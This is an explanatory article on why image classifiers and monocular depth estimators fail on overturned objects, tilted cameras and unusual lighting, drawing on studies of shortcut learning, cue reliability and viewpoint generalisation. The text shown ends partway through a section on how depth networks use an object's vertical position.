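# How vision models fail when images break the regularities their visual cues depend on

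## Visual cues and the conditions that make them reliable

A vision model is a program that takes an image and outputs information about it, such as an object's name or its distance from the camera. Most vision models learn from photographs, where usually the camera is level, objects stand upright on the ground, and light comes from above. A model can learn to use visual cues that are reliable only when images are like this. It may then be badly wrong about an image that breaks one of these conditions, even when a person has no difficulty with it.

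In the best-known case, *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google network that names the object in a picture, on images of school buses. The network correctly labelled an upright bus seen from the front. It labelled a bus lying on its side across a road "snowplow" and a bus seen from underneath "garbage truck", both with high confidence, according to Nautilus' *Why the Brain Is So Noisy* (2019). The upright bus was a computer rendering and the overturned one was a photograph, so those two pictures differ in more than pose, but the study also rotated a single rendered bus with everything else held fixed.

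Inception-v3 is an old network, but newer models have the same weakness. Ollikka (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found it in six newer types of vision network and in most of the vision-language models tested, which take images and text together. Gemini 1.5 was the exception. The chat models tested now have successors, so the result applies to the models available in 2024.

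### What an image classifier computes

Inception-v3 is an image classifier: a function that maps a grid of pixel values to one probability for each category on a fixed list. Its list has 1,000 categories. The network first computes a raw score $z_k$ for every category $k$, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

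Training starts from images with known labels. Antikythera's *Learning* gives the simplest example, a banana detector trained on many pictures of bananas and other things, each labeled with a single bit, banana or not. For each image, the training program computes a loss, typically $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the correct category, so the loss is large when that probability is low. The program then changes the network's internal weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nothing in the procedure specifies which property of the images the network should use, so it can learn to recognize school buses by any property that lowers the loss, such as yellow paint or a row of windows above a row of wheels.

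Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the most probable category matches the label. Alcorn and colleagues give 77.45% for Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, where random guessing would score about 0.1%. That figure is an average over images much like the training images, so failures on rare cases barely change it. If one test image in a thousand showed an overturned object, a network that misclassified all of them would lose a tenth of a percentage point. Such images are out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from conditions that the training data contained rarely or not at all.

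The confidence score is the probability that the network assigns to its top category. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a guide to automated content analysis, suggests treating the prediction as a guess and the score as the degree of certainty in it. But a score of 0.98 does not necessarily mean "right 98 times in 100". The softmax makes the probabilities of the listed categories add up to one, and the standard list has no entry for "none of these" or "too strange to tell". The confidence score is high when one category's raw score is well above the others, which can happen on an image unlike anything in training.

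### Cues and the regularities behind them

A cue is a measurable property of an image that a viewer or model uses to infer something about the scene. The yellow of a school bus is a cue to its category. Its boxy outline is too, but the outline is a shape-dependent cue, meaning that the object's shape produces it under given viewing conditions. Other shape-dependent cues are the shading on a surface, the arrangement of an object's parts and the edge where the object meets the ground. Turning the bus over changes all of its shape-dependent cues but not its color.

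Visual cues are reliable because of environmental regularities, which are facts about the world, or about how people take pictures, that hold in most images. Six of these regularities are relevant here.

| Regularity | Cue it supports | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects stand upright | Outline and arrangement of parts, such as windows above wheels | A bus on its side |
| The camera is level | Direction in the picture: the top of the image is up in the world | A photograph from a banking drone |
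| The ground supports objects | The point of contact with the ground, which indicates distance | A suspended crate |
| Objects of a kind have a familiar size | Size in the image, which also indicates distance | A toy car close to the lens |
| Light comes from above | Shading: a bright upper edge suggests a bulge | A lamp on the floor |
| Objects appear in their usual surroundings | Background: a road suggests a vehicle | A boat in a car park |

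Some of these conditions follow from physics, and others from people's habits. Alcorn and colleagues point out that ImageNet and similar collections reflect the viewpoints their photographers preferred. The background, in the last row of the table, is the only cue that doesn't depend on the object's shape, but it can be enough by itself. Alcorn and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers named the object correctly after experimenters had removed it from the picture, and for that reason they placed their own rendered objects against plain grey.

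Most objects have a canonical view, the one from which people usually see them and most easily recognise them. It results from photographers' habits and from objects usually being upright. An elephant's canonical view is upright and in profile. Any departure from this view can be described by yaw (rotation about the vertical axis), pitch (about the side-to-side axis) and roll (about the line of sight). If a bus faces the camera, yaw brings its side into view and keeps it on its wheels, pitch tips its nose up or down and exposes the underside or the roof, and roll lays it on its side. Roll is an in-plane rotation, which turns the object's image without changing which surfaces are visible. Yaw and pitch are out-of-plane rotations, which bring other surfaces into view.

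Tilting the camera or overturning a bus can rotate the bus by 90 degrees in an image, but tilting the camera also rotates the road, the horizon and the shadows. Overturning the bus rotates only the bus and changes how light falls on it, because one side now faces the sky. An overturned bus therefore disturbs several cues at once, and we can't tell from a wrong label which of them mattered.

### Why a single image never fixes the scene

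An image depends on the viewpoint, the lighting, and the shape, material and arrangement of the surfaces in view. Vision has to work backwards from the image to these causes, but this has no unique solution because many different objects produce the same image. *General lighting can overcome accidental viewing* (Bülthoff, Breidt and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a many-to-one mapping.

Size is the easiest cue to work out. In a simple camera, an object of length $H$ at distance $Z$ makes an image of length $h = fH/Z$, where $f$ is the focal length. A 12-metre bus at 40 metres and a 30-centimetre toy at one metre give the same $h$. We can calculate the distance from the image size only if we assume that buses are about 12 metres long.

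Shading has the same problem. Suppose a matte surface has height $s(x,y)$ towards the viewer, with slopes $s_x$ and $s_y$, and a distant light lies in direction $(l_x, l_y, l_z)$. The brightness at each point is then proportional to

$$\frac{-s_x l_x - s_y l_y + l_z}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + 1}}$$

Turning the surface inside out changes the sign of both slopes, and moving the light to the opposite side changes the sign of $l_x$ and $l_y$, so doing both leaves the expression the same. A bump under light from above and a dent under light from below therefore produce identical pixels, as long as no part of the surface casts a shadow on another. The surface's depth is also ambiguous. Adams and Elder (2014), in *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity*, rendered their test objects with the light at 68 degrees from the line of sight, and calculated that a surface 20% deeper under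 light at about 79 degrees would give the same shading.

More computing power does not remove this ambiguity, so machines need assumptions too. The classic algorithms for recovering shape from shading assume that surfaces scatter light equally in all directions and that the same light reaches every visible part. Norman and Todd (2025), in *Qualitative shape from shading*, note that natural scenes almost never meet these conditions. They cite a survey in which 19 such algorithms made systematic errors even on synthetic images that met the conditions. Many of the algorithms produced ridges and valleys that the real object lacked. People looking at the same surface under different lighting mostly report the same shape, and Norman and Todd say that nobody yet knows what information makes this possible. Another approach is to build in the human assumption that light comes from above, which *Computational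 Model for Human 3D Shape Perception From a Single Specular Image* uses to decide between a bump and a dent.

### The human assumption of overhead light

The standard demonstration is a grey disc whose brightness fades smoothly from one edge to the other. Most people see a bump when the bright edge is at the top, and a dent when the page is turned upside down. The bright edge works as a cue to shape because light usually comes from overhead.

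Adams and Elder measured people's assumption that light comes from above, which psychologists call the light-from-above prior. They showed people two shaded objects with opposite gradients, rotated the gradients in steps of 15 degrees, and asked whether one of the objects bulged outwards or inwards. The direction that drew the most "outwards" answers marks the centre of the prior. On average it was 3.0 degrees from directly overhead, with a standard error of 3.8, so it was not distinguishable from straight up. The prior was also broad, with a full width at half height of 68.9 degrees, so a direction about 34 degrees off centre still had half the weight of the most favoured one.

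Other experiments put the centre further to the left. Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021), in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, found it 22 degrees left of overhead in 20 Japanese students and 15 degrees left in 20 participants in Milan. The bias nearly disappeared when the same people judged how dark a surface looked rather than its shape. *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows* collects earlier results, which range from about 8 to 30 degrees left and differ between left- and right-handers and between first-language readers of Hebrew and English. The direction probably can't be described more precisely than "roughly overhead" across people and tasks.

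The assumption that light comes from above is a default that better evidence can override. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, printed shaded discs on paper and varied the position of the lamp in the room. Under an overhead lamp, all five observers judged every disc as though it were lit from above. With the lamp below the page, only 48% of judgements were consistent with light from above. This fell to 35% when a board kept the lamp's beam off the paper, so knowing where the lamp was seems to have mattered more than any reflection on the page. The groups with the lamp below were small (14 people without the board and 9 with it), and individuals differed a lot. Without the board, six of the 14 judged the discs as though they were lit from the lamp's position. Other assumptions can also override the default. In one experiment in *Directional Bias in the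 Perception of Cast Shadows*, a preference for seeing bulges overrode it completely.

It is less clear what "above" refers to. Matthews, Mills and Sapir (2025), in *Three-dimensional shape from shading is modulated by top-down attention*, review experiments in which people tilted their heads. When participants searched a display quickly, the top of the retina served as "above", but when they judged shape, the direction of gravity had an influence. An image classifier has no inner ear to sense gravity, so if the camera rolls, any information it has about the true vertical must come from the image.

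### Missing cues, misleading cues and real ambiguity

When an image breaks a regularity, a cue may be absent. A view of a bus from underneath hides the windows and the front, so a model that relies on them has no cue it can use, even though the wheels, axles and long frame are visible.

A cue can also be present but misleading, for people as well as models. In *Lighting-from-above prior in biological motion perception*, Fedorov, Dijkstra and Giese (2018) showed observers a walking figure and moved the light from above it to below. The observers then saw the figure walking in the opposite direction, though its movement had not changed.

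Sometimes an image does not contain enough information to determine what it shows. Bülthoff and colleagues rendered a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, from a viewpoint at which it looks like a diamond with one dark half and one bright half. Seventeen observers saw it sometimes as a solid and sometimes as two flat painted triangles, and both readings fit the picture. They saw a solid far more consistently when the object cast a shadow on the surface beneath it. A wrong answer about the image without the shadow would not be evidence of a defect in the viewer.

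An error counts against a model only when a cue is missing or misleading, because the image then still holds enough information for a correct answer. These cases can be hard to distinguish from ambiguous images. An unusual view is not necessarily ambiguous, and the usual check is whether people can name the object from the same image. Ollikka found that people are very good at this with unusual poses, but that their performance fell to the level of the networks when the image appeared only briefly, so the check must give people enough time. In some poses, no one could recognize the object, such as a bus so close that its yellow panels fill the frame. A failure rate over random poses will include some images of this kind, and Alcorn and colleagues themselves call classifying an object in an arbitrary pose ill-posed.

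The wheels, windows and colour of the overturned bus across the road are all visible. But a network that labels it a "snowplow" may have lost the upright outline it depended on, or it may equally have detected something plow-like in the overturned shape. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that change one cue at a time.

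## Why training favours such cues: theory and controlled training sets

A network trained on photographs learns a rule for labelling images, but usually several different rules would fit the photographs about equally well. These rules can give completely different labels to an image of an overturned bus. To find out why training favours one rule over the others, researchers have developed theory for simple networks and built training sets in which they control how often each regularity holds.

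### Rules that fit the same images

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training images. Some get the training images right but fail on new images of the same kind, which is overfitting. Shortcuts and the intended solution both succeed on new images from the same source, so standard benchmarks, whose test images come from that source, don't distinguish the two. The difference shows only when conditions change, because shortcuts then fail while the intended solution still works.

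Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could classify these images correctly, based on the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network scored well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned the location rule.

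That rule is less simple than it sounds, because neither "top" nor "left" predicts the category alone. The network had to combine the two, and it still learned this rule before shape. Its design also mattered. It was fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. The people who set the task expected the network to use shape, but nothing in the images indicated that shape was the intended answer.

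This also happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Researchers don't agree on what makes a rule a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three definitions: the cue fails when the distribution of images changes, its correlation with the label is not causal, or small adversarial changes to the image can defeat it. A bus's upright outline may not be a shortcut on the causal definition, because the bus's own shape produces it, unlike the grass behind a cow. But a rule that depends on the upright outline fails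 when the bus tips over, so the first definition, which Geirhos and colleagues also use, suits these failures best.

### An invented example

Here is an invented example of why a shortcut can win. Suppose that a network can learn either of two rules for naming vehicles. The cue rule uses the upright outline and is right for 99% of ordinary views but only 10% of views that break the regularity. The shape rule uses the vehicle's three-dimensional shape and is right for 95% of both. If a share $q$ of the images are broken views, the accuracy of the cue rule is

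$$0.99(1-q) + 0.10q = 0.99 - 0.89q$$

When 1% of the training views are broken, the cue rule scores about 98.1% in training, three percentage points higher than the shape rule. On a test set with half its views broken, the cue rule scores 54.5%, while the shape rule still scores 95%. The shape rule scores higher in training only when more than about 4.5% of the training views are broken.

The network could also learn both rules and use the shape rule only for broken views. This would score about 99.0% on the training set, less than one point above the cue rule alone. For that small gain the network would have to learn a second rule and also when to switch to it. (Counting correct answers is a simplification. Training minimises the loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, so rare views probably have somewhat more influence than their share suggests.)

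The example also assumes that the two rules are equally easy to learn, which in practice they rarely are.

### Predictive cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The invented example varied only predictivity.

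To vary both, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example had two hidden values, a "core" value $z_c$ and a "shortcut" value $z_s$. Both followed bell curves centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with a different $\mu$ for each value. The best guess from one value alone is its sign, and its predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that this guess is right:

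$$\rho = \Pr(y = \mathrm{sign}(z)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{erf}\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

The network did not receive these values directly. Its input was a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are amplification factors. Increasing $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut value more available without making it any more predictive.

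The core value indicated the correct class 90% of the time. After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified 900 combinations of the two values, including some in which the values indicated different classes. Hermann and colleagues compared its answers with those of the statistically optimal classifier, because the two values were correlated and so even an optimal classifier makes some use of the shortcut. Their measure, the shortcut bias, runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the optimal classifier does.

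When the core and shortcut values were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the shortcut, which was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive than the core value, and in one such case the bias toward it was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

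Hermann and colleagues also derived the bias mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. With ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core value when

$$\alpha_s^2 \mu_s^2 > \alpha_c^2 \mu_c^2$$

The bias therefore depends on the product of amplification and class separation. A core value that is right 90% of the time has $\mu_c \approx 1.28$, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has $\mu_s \approx 1.04$, so amplifying the shortcut by about 1.24 is enough to shift the bias towards it. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size, because the derivation relies on several approximations and the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. Hermann and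 colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but their proof covers only one kind of two-layer network.

They found the same preference with images. In one test, ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, classified images in which the two values set the colours of a circle and a square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied on it too much, even though it was less predictive. They then trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds against land or water backgrounds. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy.

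None of these tests varied an object's pose. An upright outline seems likely to be an available cue, since it is large and a network can extract it without working out the object's three-dimensional shape, but this is an inference from results about size, colour and background.

Availability also seems to affect when a network learns a cue. Li and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), using digits whose colour usually matched their class. The networks learned the colour quickly and relied mainly on shape only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the bias towards the colour shortcut, even though the noise carried no information about the class. Using fewer images for each weight update weakened this bias. Li and colleagues explain these results with a model in which training examples compete to strengthen either a shortcut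 part of the network or a core part. They assume that the two parts already exist and don't interact, which only a study of a network's internal representations could confirm.

### How reliable a shortcut has to be

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied the reliability of a single cue in small steps. They gave every class its own texture, laid textures over the images, and set the probability $p$ that the texture matched the object. They call this probability cue precision. With $K$ classes, the texture carries

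$$I = \log_2 K - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2(K-1)$$

bits of information about the label, where $H(p) = -(1-p)\log_2(1-p) - p\log_2 p$ measures the uncertainty about whether the texture matches. For ten classes the information is zero at $p = 0.10$, where the texture matches only by chance, about 1.7 bits at $p = 0.75$, and 3.3 bits at $p = 1$.

They ran one study on artificial shapes, two on textured digits and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the main CIFAR-10 comparison, they froze the weights of six existing networks and trained a simple classifier on each network's output, with raw pixels as a seventh input. They then tested these classifiers on cue-conflict images, in which the object belonged to one class and the texture to another. The table gives averages over the seven inputs.

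| Texture during training | Accuracy when texture matches as in training | Conflict images classified by object | Conflict images classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.10$ | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| $p = 0.25$ | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| $p = 0.50$ | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| $p = 0.75$ | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| $p = 1$ | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| $p = 1$, degraded images | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

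Accuracy on the ordinary test rises to 100% as accuracy on conflict images falls, so the ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem. Most of the drop on conflict images comes at the highest values of $p$. Accuracy falls by 12 percentage points between $p = 0.10$ and $p = 0.75$, and by another 33.5 between $p = 0.75$ and $p = 1$. At $p = 0.75$, a quarter of the training images still contradict the texture, and a rule based on the object does better on those images, but at $p = 1$ the training set contains no such images.

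The last row shows that training on degraded images did not make the classifier rely on a more robust cue than texture, because the texture still predicted the label perfectly. Park and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers trained with unreliable textures simply fitted their training data less closely. For one network, the classifier trained at $p = 0.50$ and the one trained on degraded images had almost the same ordinary accuracy (89.4% and 89.1%), but the first classified 72.5% of the conflict images by object and the second only 3.7%.

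The word "early" in the title is harder to justify. Park and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 at different values of $p$, then fine-tuned them on images in which the texture was highly predictive. Before fine-tuning, the networks trained at $p = 0.10$ classified 30.5% of conflict images by object, against 8.8% for those trained at $p = 0.75$. After one pass through the new images, the first figure fell to 4.7%. After 48 passes, all the networks followed the texture every time. The benefit survived the first pass better with digits, where a small convolutional network first trained at $p = 0.25$ still classified 63.3% of conflict images by object, against 12.5% after training at $p = 0.75$. A cue's reliability early in training therefore affects how fast a network adopts it, but on CIFAR-10 the final behaviour depended on the cue's reliability in the latest training.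 Park and colleagues conclude that the cue must stay unreliable throughout fine-tuning.

Their textures are artificial, and the preference for texture over shape that networks learn from ordinary photographs is a separate question. But an upright pose is also a cue that almost always matches the label. In a collection with almost no overturned buses, its reliability is close to $p = 1$ in the table.

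### Withholding some views of some objects

Experiments with viewpoint use the same approach. *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network trained on one car only from the front and another only from the side could recognise the first car from the side.

They arranged each dataset as a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. Biased-Cars, which they made for the study, contains 15,000 realistic renderings of five car models in street scenes, with the yaw divided into five ranges of 18 degrees, so the grid has 25 cells. They also used iLab, a set of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and handwritten digits at different positions and sizes. They withheld one cell in every row and column of each grid for testing. They then trained networks on growing numbers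 of the remaining cells but kept the total number of images fixed (3,400 for Biased-Cars and 70,000 for iLab), so more cells meant fewer images of each combination.

As the number of combinations in the training set grew, accuracy on the withheld ones rose substantially, while accuracy on new images of the familiar ones fell somewhat. To rule out the possibility that accuracy rose only because a set with more combinations is more likely to include angles close to the withheld ones, Madan and colleagues repeated the experiment, starting with the closest angles and adding ever more distant ones. Accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose. The number of training images never changed, so the improvement came from their variety.

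The networks had to identify both the category and the viewpoint. The shared design used one network that split only at its final layers, while the separate design used a different network for each task. The shared design did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, which is the usual argument for letting related tasks share a network, but the separate design did far better on withheld combinations. Designs that split partway fell in between, doing worse the later they split. A separate design with an eighth as many neurons as the widest shared one still clearly beat it, so the extra neurons in two networks don't explain the result.

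Madan and colleagues explain the difference by what individual neurons respond to. A neuron that responds to a Ford Thunderbird only when it faces the camera is no help with a Thunderbird seen from the side. Recognising the car from a new angle requires a neuron that is selective for the car and invariant to the viewpoint. They scored both properties. If $\hat{a}$ is a neuron's average activity for its preferred category, $\bar{a}$ its average for the others, and $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ its highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints, then

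$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

For example, a neuron with an average activity of 0.8 for Thunderbirds and 0.2 for other cars has a selectivity $S$ of 0.6. If its activity for Thunderbirds ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 as the car turns, its invariance $I$ and specialisation $\Gamma$ are also 0.6.

A network that must also report the viewpoint needs the opposite kind of neuron, selective for the viewpoint and invariant to the car. In the shared design, both kinds had to develop in the same layers, and the scores were lower. Specialisation and accuracy on the withheld combinations both rose with the number of combinations in training. This is a correlation. Madan and colleagues changed the training data and the network's design but did not alter the neurons directly, so specialisation could be a by-product of whatever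 improved accuracy.

Every withheld combination in the main experiment paired a familiar car with a familiar viewpoint. An overturned bus is a harder case if a network has trained on hardly any overturned objects. An additional test came closer to this case by training networks on views from the front to the side of the cars, then testing whether they could name the cars in views from the side to the back. More varied training and separate networks helped there too.

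### Which new orientations a network recognises

In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) rotated objects in all three dimensions. Their networks had to tell 50 individual aeroplanes apart, so guessing would score 2%. Each training set had 200,000 images, which showed between 10 and 40 of the aeroplanes in every orientation and the others only in a narrow range, for example with the nose pointing down. The networks then had to identify these other aeroplanes in all the remaining orientations. Cooper and colleagues repeated the experiment with cars and with irregular objects made of blocks.

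The networks did well in some new orientations and failed in others, and the pattern was regular enough to predict. Any two orientations differ by a single rotation through some angle $\phi$ about some axis $e$. For each new orientation, Cooper and colleagues compared it with every orientation in the narrow training range and calculated

$$A = \max\left(1 - \frac{\phi}{\pi}\right), \qquad E = \max\,|c \cdot e|$$

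where $c$ is the direction of the camera. $A$ is high if a small turn is enough to reach a familiar orientation. $E$ is high if the turn is in-plane. They added versions of both measures for views with a matching silhouette, such as an aeroplane from behind when the network has trained on it from the front. The combined prediction had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the networks' actual accuracy in every condition. In orientations that none of the measures covered, accuracy was at or below chance.

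Accuracy below chance means that the networks were systematically choosing wrong answers. This is plausibly because only the fully seen aeroplanes appeared in those orientations during training, so a network could learn the shortcut that any aeroplane in such an orientation must be one of them.

Adding more fully seen aeroplanes improved accuracy on the partly seen ones, mostly for in-plane rotations. Cooper and colleagues propose that neurons become tuned to parts or features that many aeroplanes share. A neuron that learns from the fully seen aeroplanes to respond to a feature in many orientations would respond the same way when a partly seen aeroplane has that feature. In line with this, neurons that were more invariant for the fully seen aeroplanes were also more invariant for the partly seen ones, and networks with more invariant neurons were more accurate. The improvement also carried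 over from aeroplanes to the block objects. As with specialised neurons, this evidence is correlational. It also does not explain why the benefit is mostly limited to in-plane rotations, though Cooper and colleagues suspect that out-of-plane rotations are harder because parts of the object hide other parts.

If the results for these aeroplanes also hold for the school bus, training on other vehicles in every orientation should help networks recognise the bus on its side, which is roughly an in-plane rotation, but should help much less with the view from underneath. Photograph collections show few objects in every orientation, which may be why Inception-v3 failed on both views. The pattern hardly changed when Cooper and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet. Randomly rotating all the training images in the plane raised accuracy, but only in the orientations the networks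 could already partly handle.

### Failures when no view is missing

These results suggest including every view in the training set as a simple remedy. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) built such a set by rendering about half a million images of objects from 11 categories. They chose the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view uniformly at random, along with the position, size and colour of one to four lights. Upside-down views were as common as upright ones. All the objects had the same background and the same plain material, so neither could serve as a shortcut.

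On new images from the same distribution, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch was right 75% of the time, one already trained on ImageNet 76%, and a vision transformer (a newer network that processes an image as patches) 58%. A network designed to tolerate small shifts of the image did best, at 82%. Madan and colleagues plotted the errors against the camera settings and found no clear pattern. Unlike people, the networks did not make noticeably more errors on upside-down or other unusual views.

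They then used a method called CMA-Search to look for errors close to correctly classified images. It starts from one such image, tries slightly different camera settings, keeps the ones that bring the network closest to an error, and searches again around those. All the settings it tries are within the range used in training. For ResNet-18, it found an error near 71% of correctly classified images, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera's position. For the vision transformer, the figures were 85% and 1.34%. Changing only the lights produced an error in 42% of cases for ResNet-18, with a larger average change of 6.52%.

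The 71% comes from a deliberate search for the worst case, so it is not an error rate. A network that is wrong about a quarter of the time will often have an error somewhere nearby, but the search also shows how small a change is needed to reach one. Some random views may be ambiguous even for people, but a tiny camera movement is unlikely to make a clear view ambiguous.

Unseen views therefore explain only part of the problem, because a network may learn a rule that breaks down between neighbouring views even if its training set favours no view over another. But the same experiment supports the idea that the training set causes the weakness on overturned objects, since it did not appear when such objects were common in training.

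Unseen views could still be the whole problem, since each object appeared in only 1,000 images, which is very few for a scene with at least 21 adjustable settings. A result from Madan and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They trained networks to separate two clearly distinct clouds of random points. Even networks with more than 99% accuracy had errors close to every correctly classified point until the training set became extremely large. Going from 20 dimensions to 100 increased the number of training points needed almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions even ten million points were not enough. Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions made no difference. If images behave the same way, a training set can include every kind of view but may not be able to cover them densely enough.

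### Small networks and web-trained ones

In these experiments the researchers chose the training images, so they could change which images they used while keeping the network and the number of images the same. If accuracy on withheld combinations then rises, the choice of images must be the cause. Tests of finished commercial models can't establish this, because those models differ from one another in data, size and design all at once.

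It is much less certain that large models trained on web images behave the same way. Cooper and colleagues note that they studied only fairly small networks trained on labelled images. There are reasons to expect either outcome. Geirhos and colleagues argue that very large datasets still contain systematic biases. In the invented example, the cue rule wins because of the share of broken views, which doesn't change if the collection grows a thousandfold. But a larger collection probably includes more objects photographed from many sides, and Cooper and colleagues found that such objects help with the others.

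There is little direct evidence. Madan and colleagues used CMA-Search on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match web images with text, and found small changes of viewpoint that made it misclassify ImageNet photographs. However, a second network generated the new views, so these images may not resemble the training data, and the results are individual examples without a failure rate. The frozen networks that Park and colleagues tested included DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which were trained on large image collections. Only the added classifier learned the texture shortcut, so the tests don't show which cues the two networks themselves had learned to use.

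Gemini 1.5 was the exception in Ollikka's test of unusual poses, which suggests that some large models avoid the problem. Google has not published the images that Gemini 1.5 was trained on, so outsiders can't tell whether more varied poses, the size of the model or something else explains its result.

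## Moving the camera and the objects in depth estimation

Monocular depth estimation takes a single image and produces a depth map, which gives a distance for every pixel. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. Metric models give distances in metres, while relative models give them only up to an unknown scale and often an unknown shift, so if $D$ is a correct depth map, $\alpha D + \beta$ counts as equally correct. In both versions, a single image doesn't determine the distances by itself, so the network has to rely on cues learned from its training images.

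Errors are easier to predict in depth estimation than in classification. For depth, we can write down the cue, the conditions it needs and the error that results when one of those conditions fails, whereas nobody can calculate which wrong label a classifier will give an overturned bus.

### Distance from the point of contact with the ground

Suppose that a level camera is at height $h$ above flat ground and has a focal length of $f$ pixels. The horizon runs through the middle of the image, because a level line of sight never meets the ground. The line of sight to a point on the ground at distance $Z$ drops by $h$ over that distance. Inside the camera the same line drops by $d$ pixels over the focal length, so by similar triangles $d/f = h/Z$, or

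$$d = \frac{fh}{Z}, \qquad Z = \frac{fh}{d}$$

where $d$ is how far below the horizon the object meets the ground in the image. This gives the distance to an object without any knowledge of what it is or how large it is. But the ground must be flat, the object must stand on it, and the camera's height and the position of the horizon must be known.

For example, if $f = 720$ pixels and $h = 1.65$ metres, which are plausible values for a camera on a car, an object 20 metres away meets the ground 59.4 pixels below the horizon. The table shows what the formula gives if one condition fails and nothing corrects for it.

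| Condition that fails | Contact point below the expected horizon | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 pixels | 20.0 m |
| Camera pitched up by 1° | 72.0 pixels | 16.5 m |
| Camera pitched down by 1° | 46.8 pixels | 25.4 m |
| Camera rolled by 5°, object 200 pixels to one side | 76.6 or 41.7 pixels | 15.5 or 28.5 m |
| Camera 1.2 m above the ground | 43.2 pixels | 27.5 m |
| Object raised 0.5 m off the ground | 41.4 pixels | 28.7 m |

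Pitching the camera by one degree shifts everything near the horizon by about 12.6 pixels, whatever its distance. This changes the calculated distance more for distant objects, because their contact points with the ground are close to the horizon. An object 40 metres away is calculated to be at 28 or 69 metres, depending on the direction of the pitch. Raising an object by half a metre multiplies its calculated distance by 1.43, however far away it is.

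### Vertical position and size

A network could rely on the familiar size of cars instead of this cue. In ordinary driving scenes the two cues agree, so a standard test can't show which one the network uses.

*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) tested MonoDepth and three other networks to find out which cue they use. The test images were altered versions of driving scenes from KITTI, a dataset photographed with a camera fixed to a car. All four networks date from 2017 or 2018, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still a good example of how to identify a cue.

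They cut cars and other objects out of some KITTI images and pasted them into free spaces in others, such as an empty lane. They then made each object appear farther away, up to three times its original distance, in steps of 0.1 times that distance. In one set of images, both the object's size and its vertical position changed, as they would in reality. In another, the object moved up towards the horizon but kept its size, and in a third, it shrank but still met the road at the same point. They measured the estimated distance over a flat area on the front or rear of the car, so that errors in the car's estimated length would not affect the measurement.

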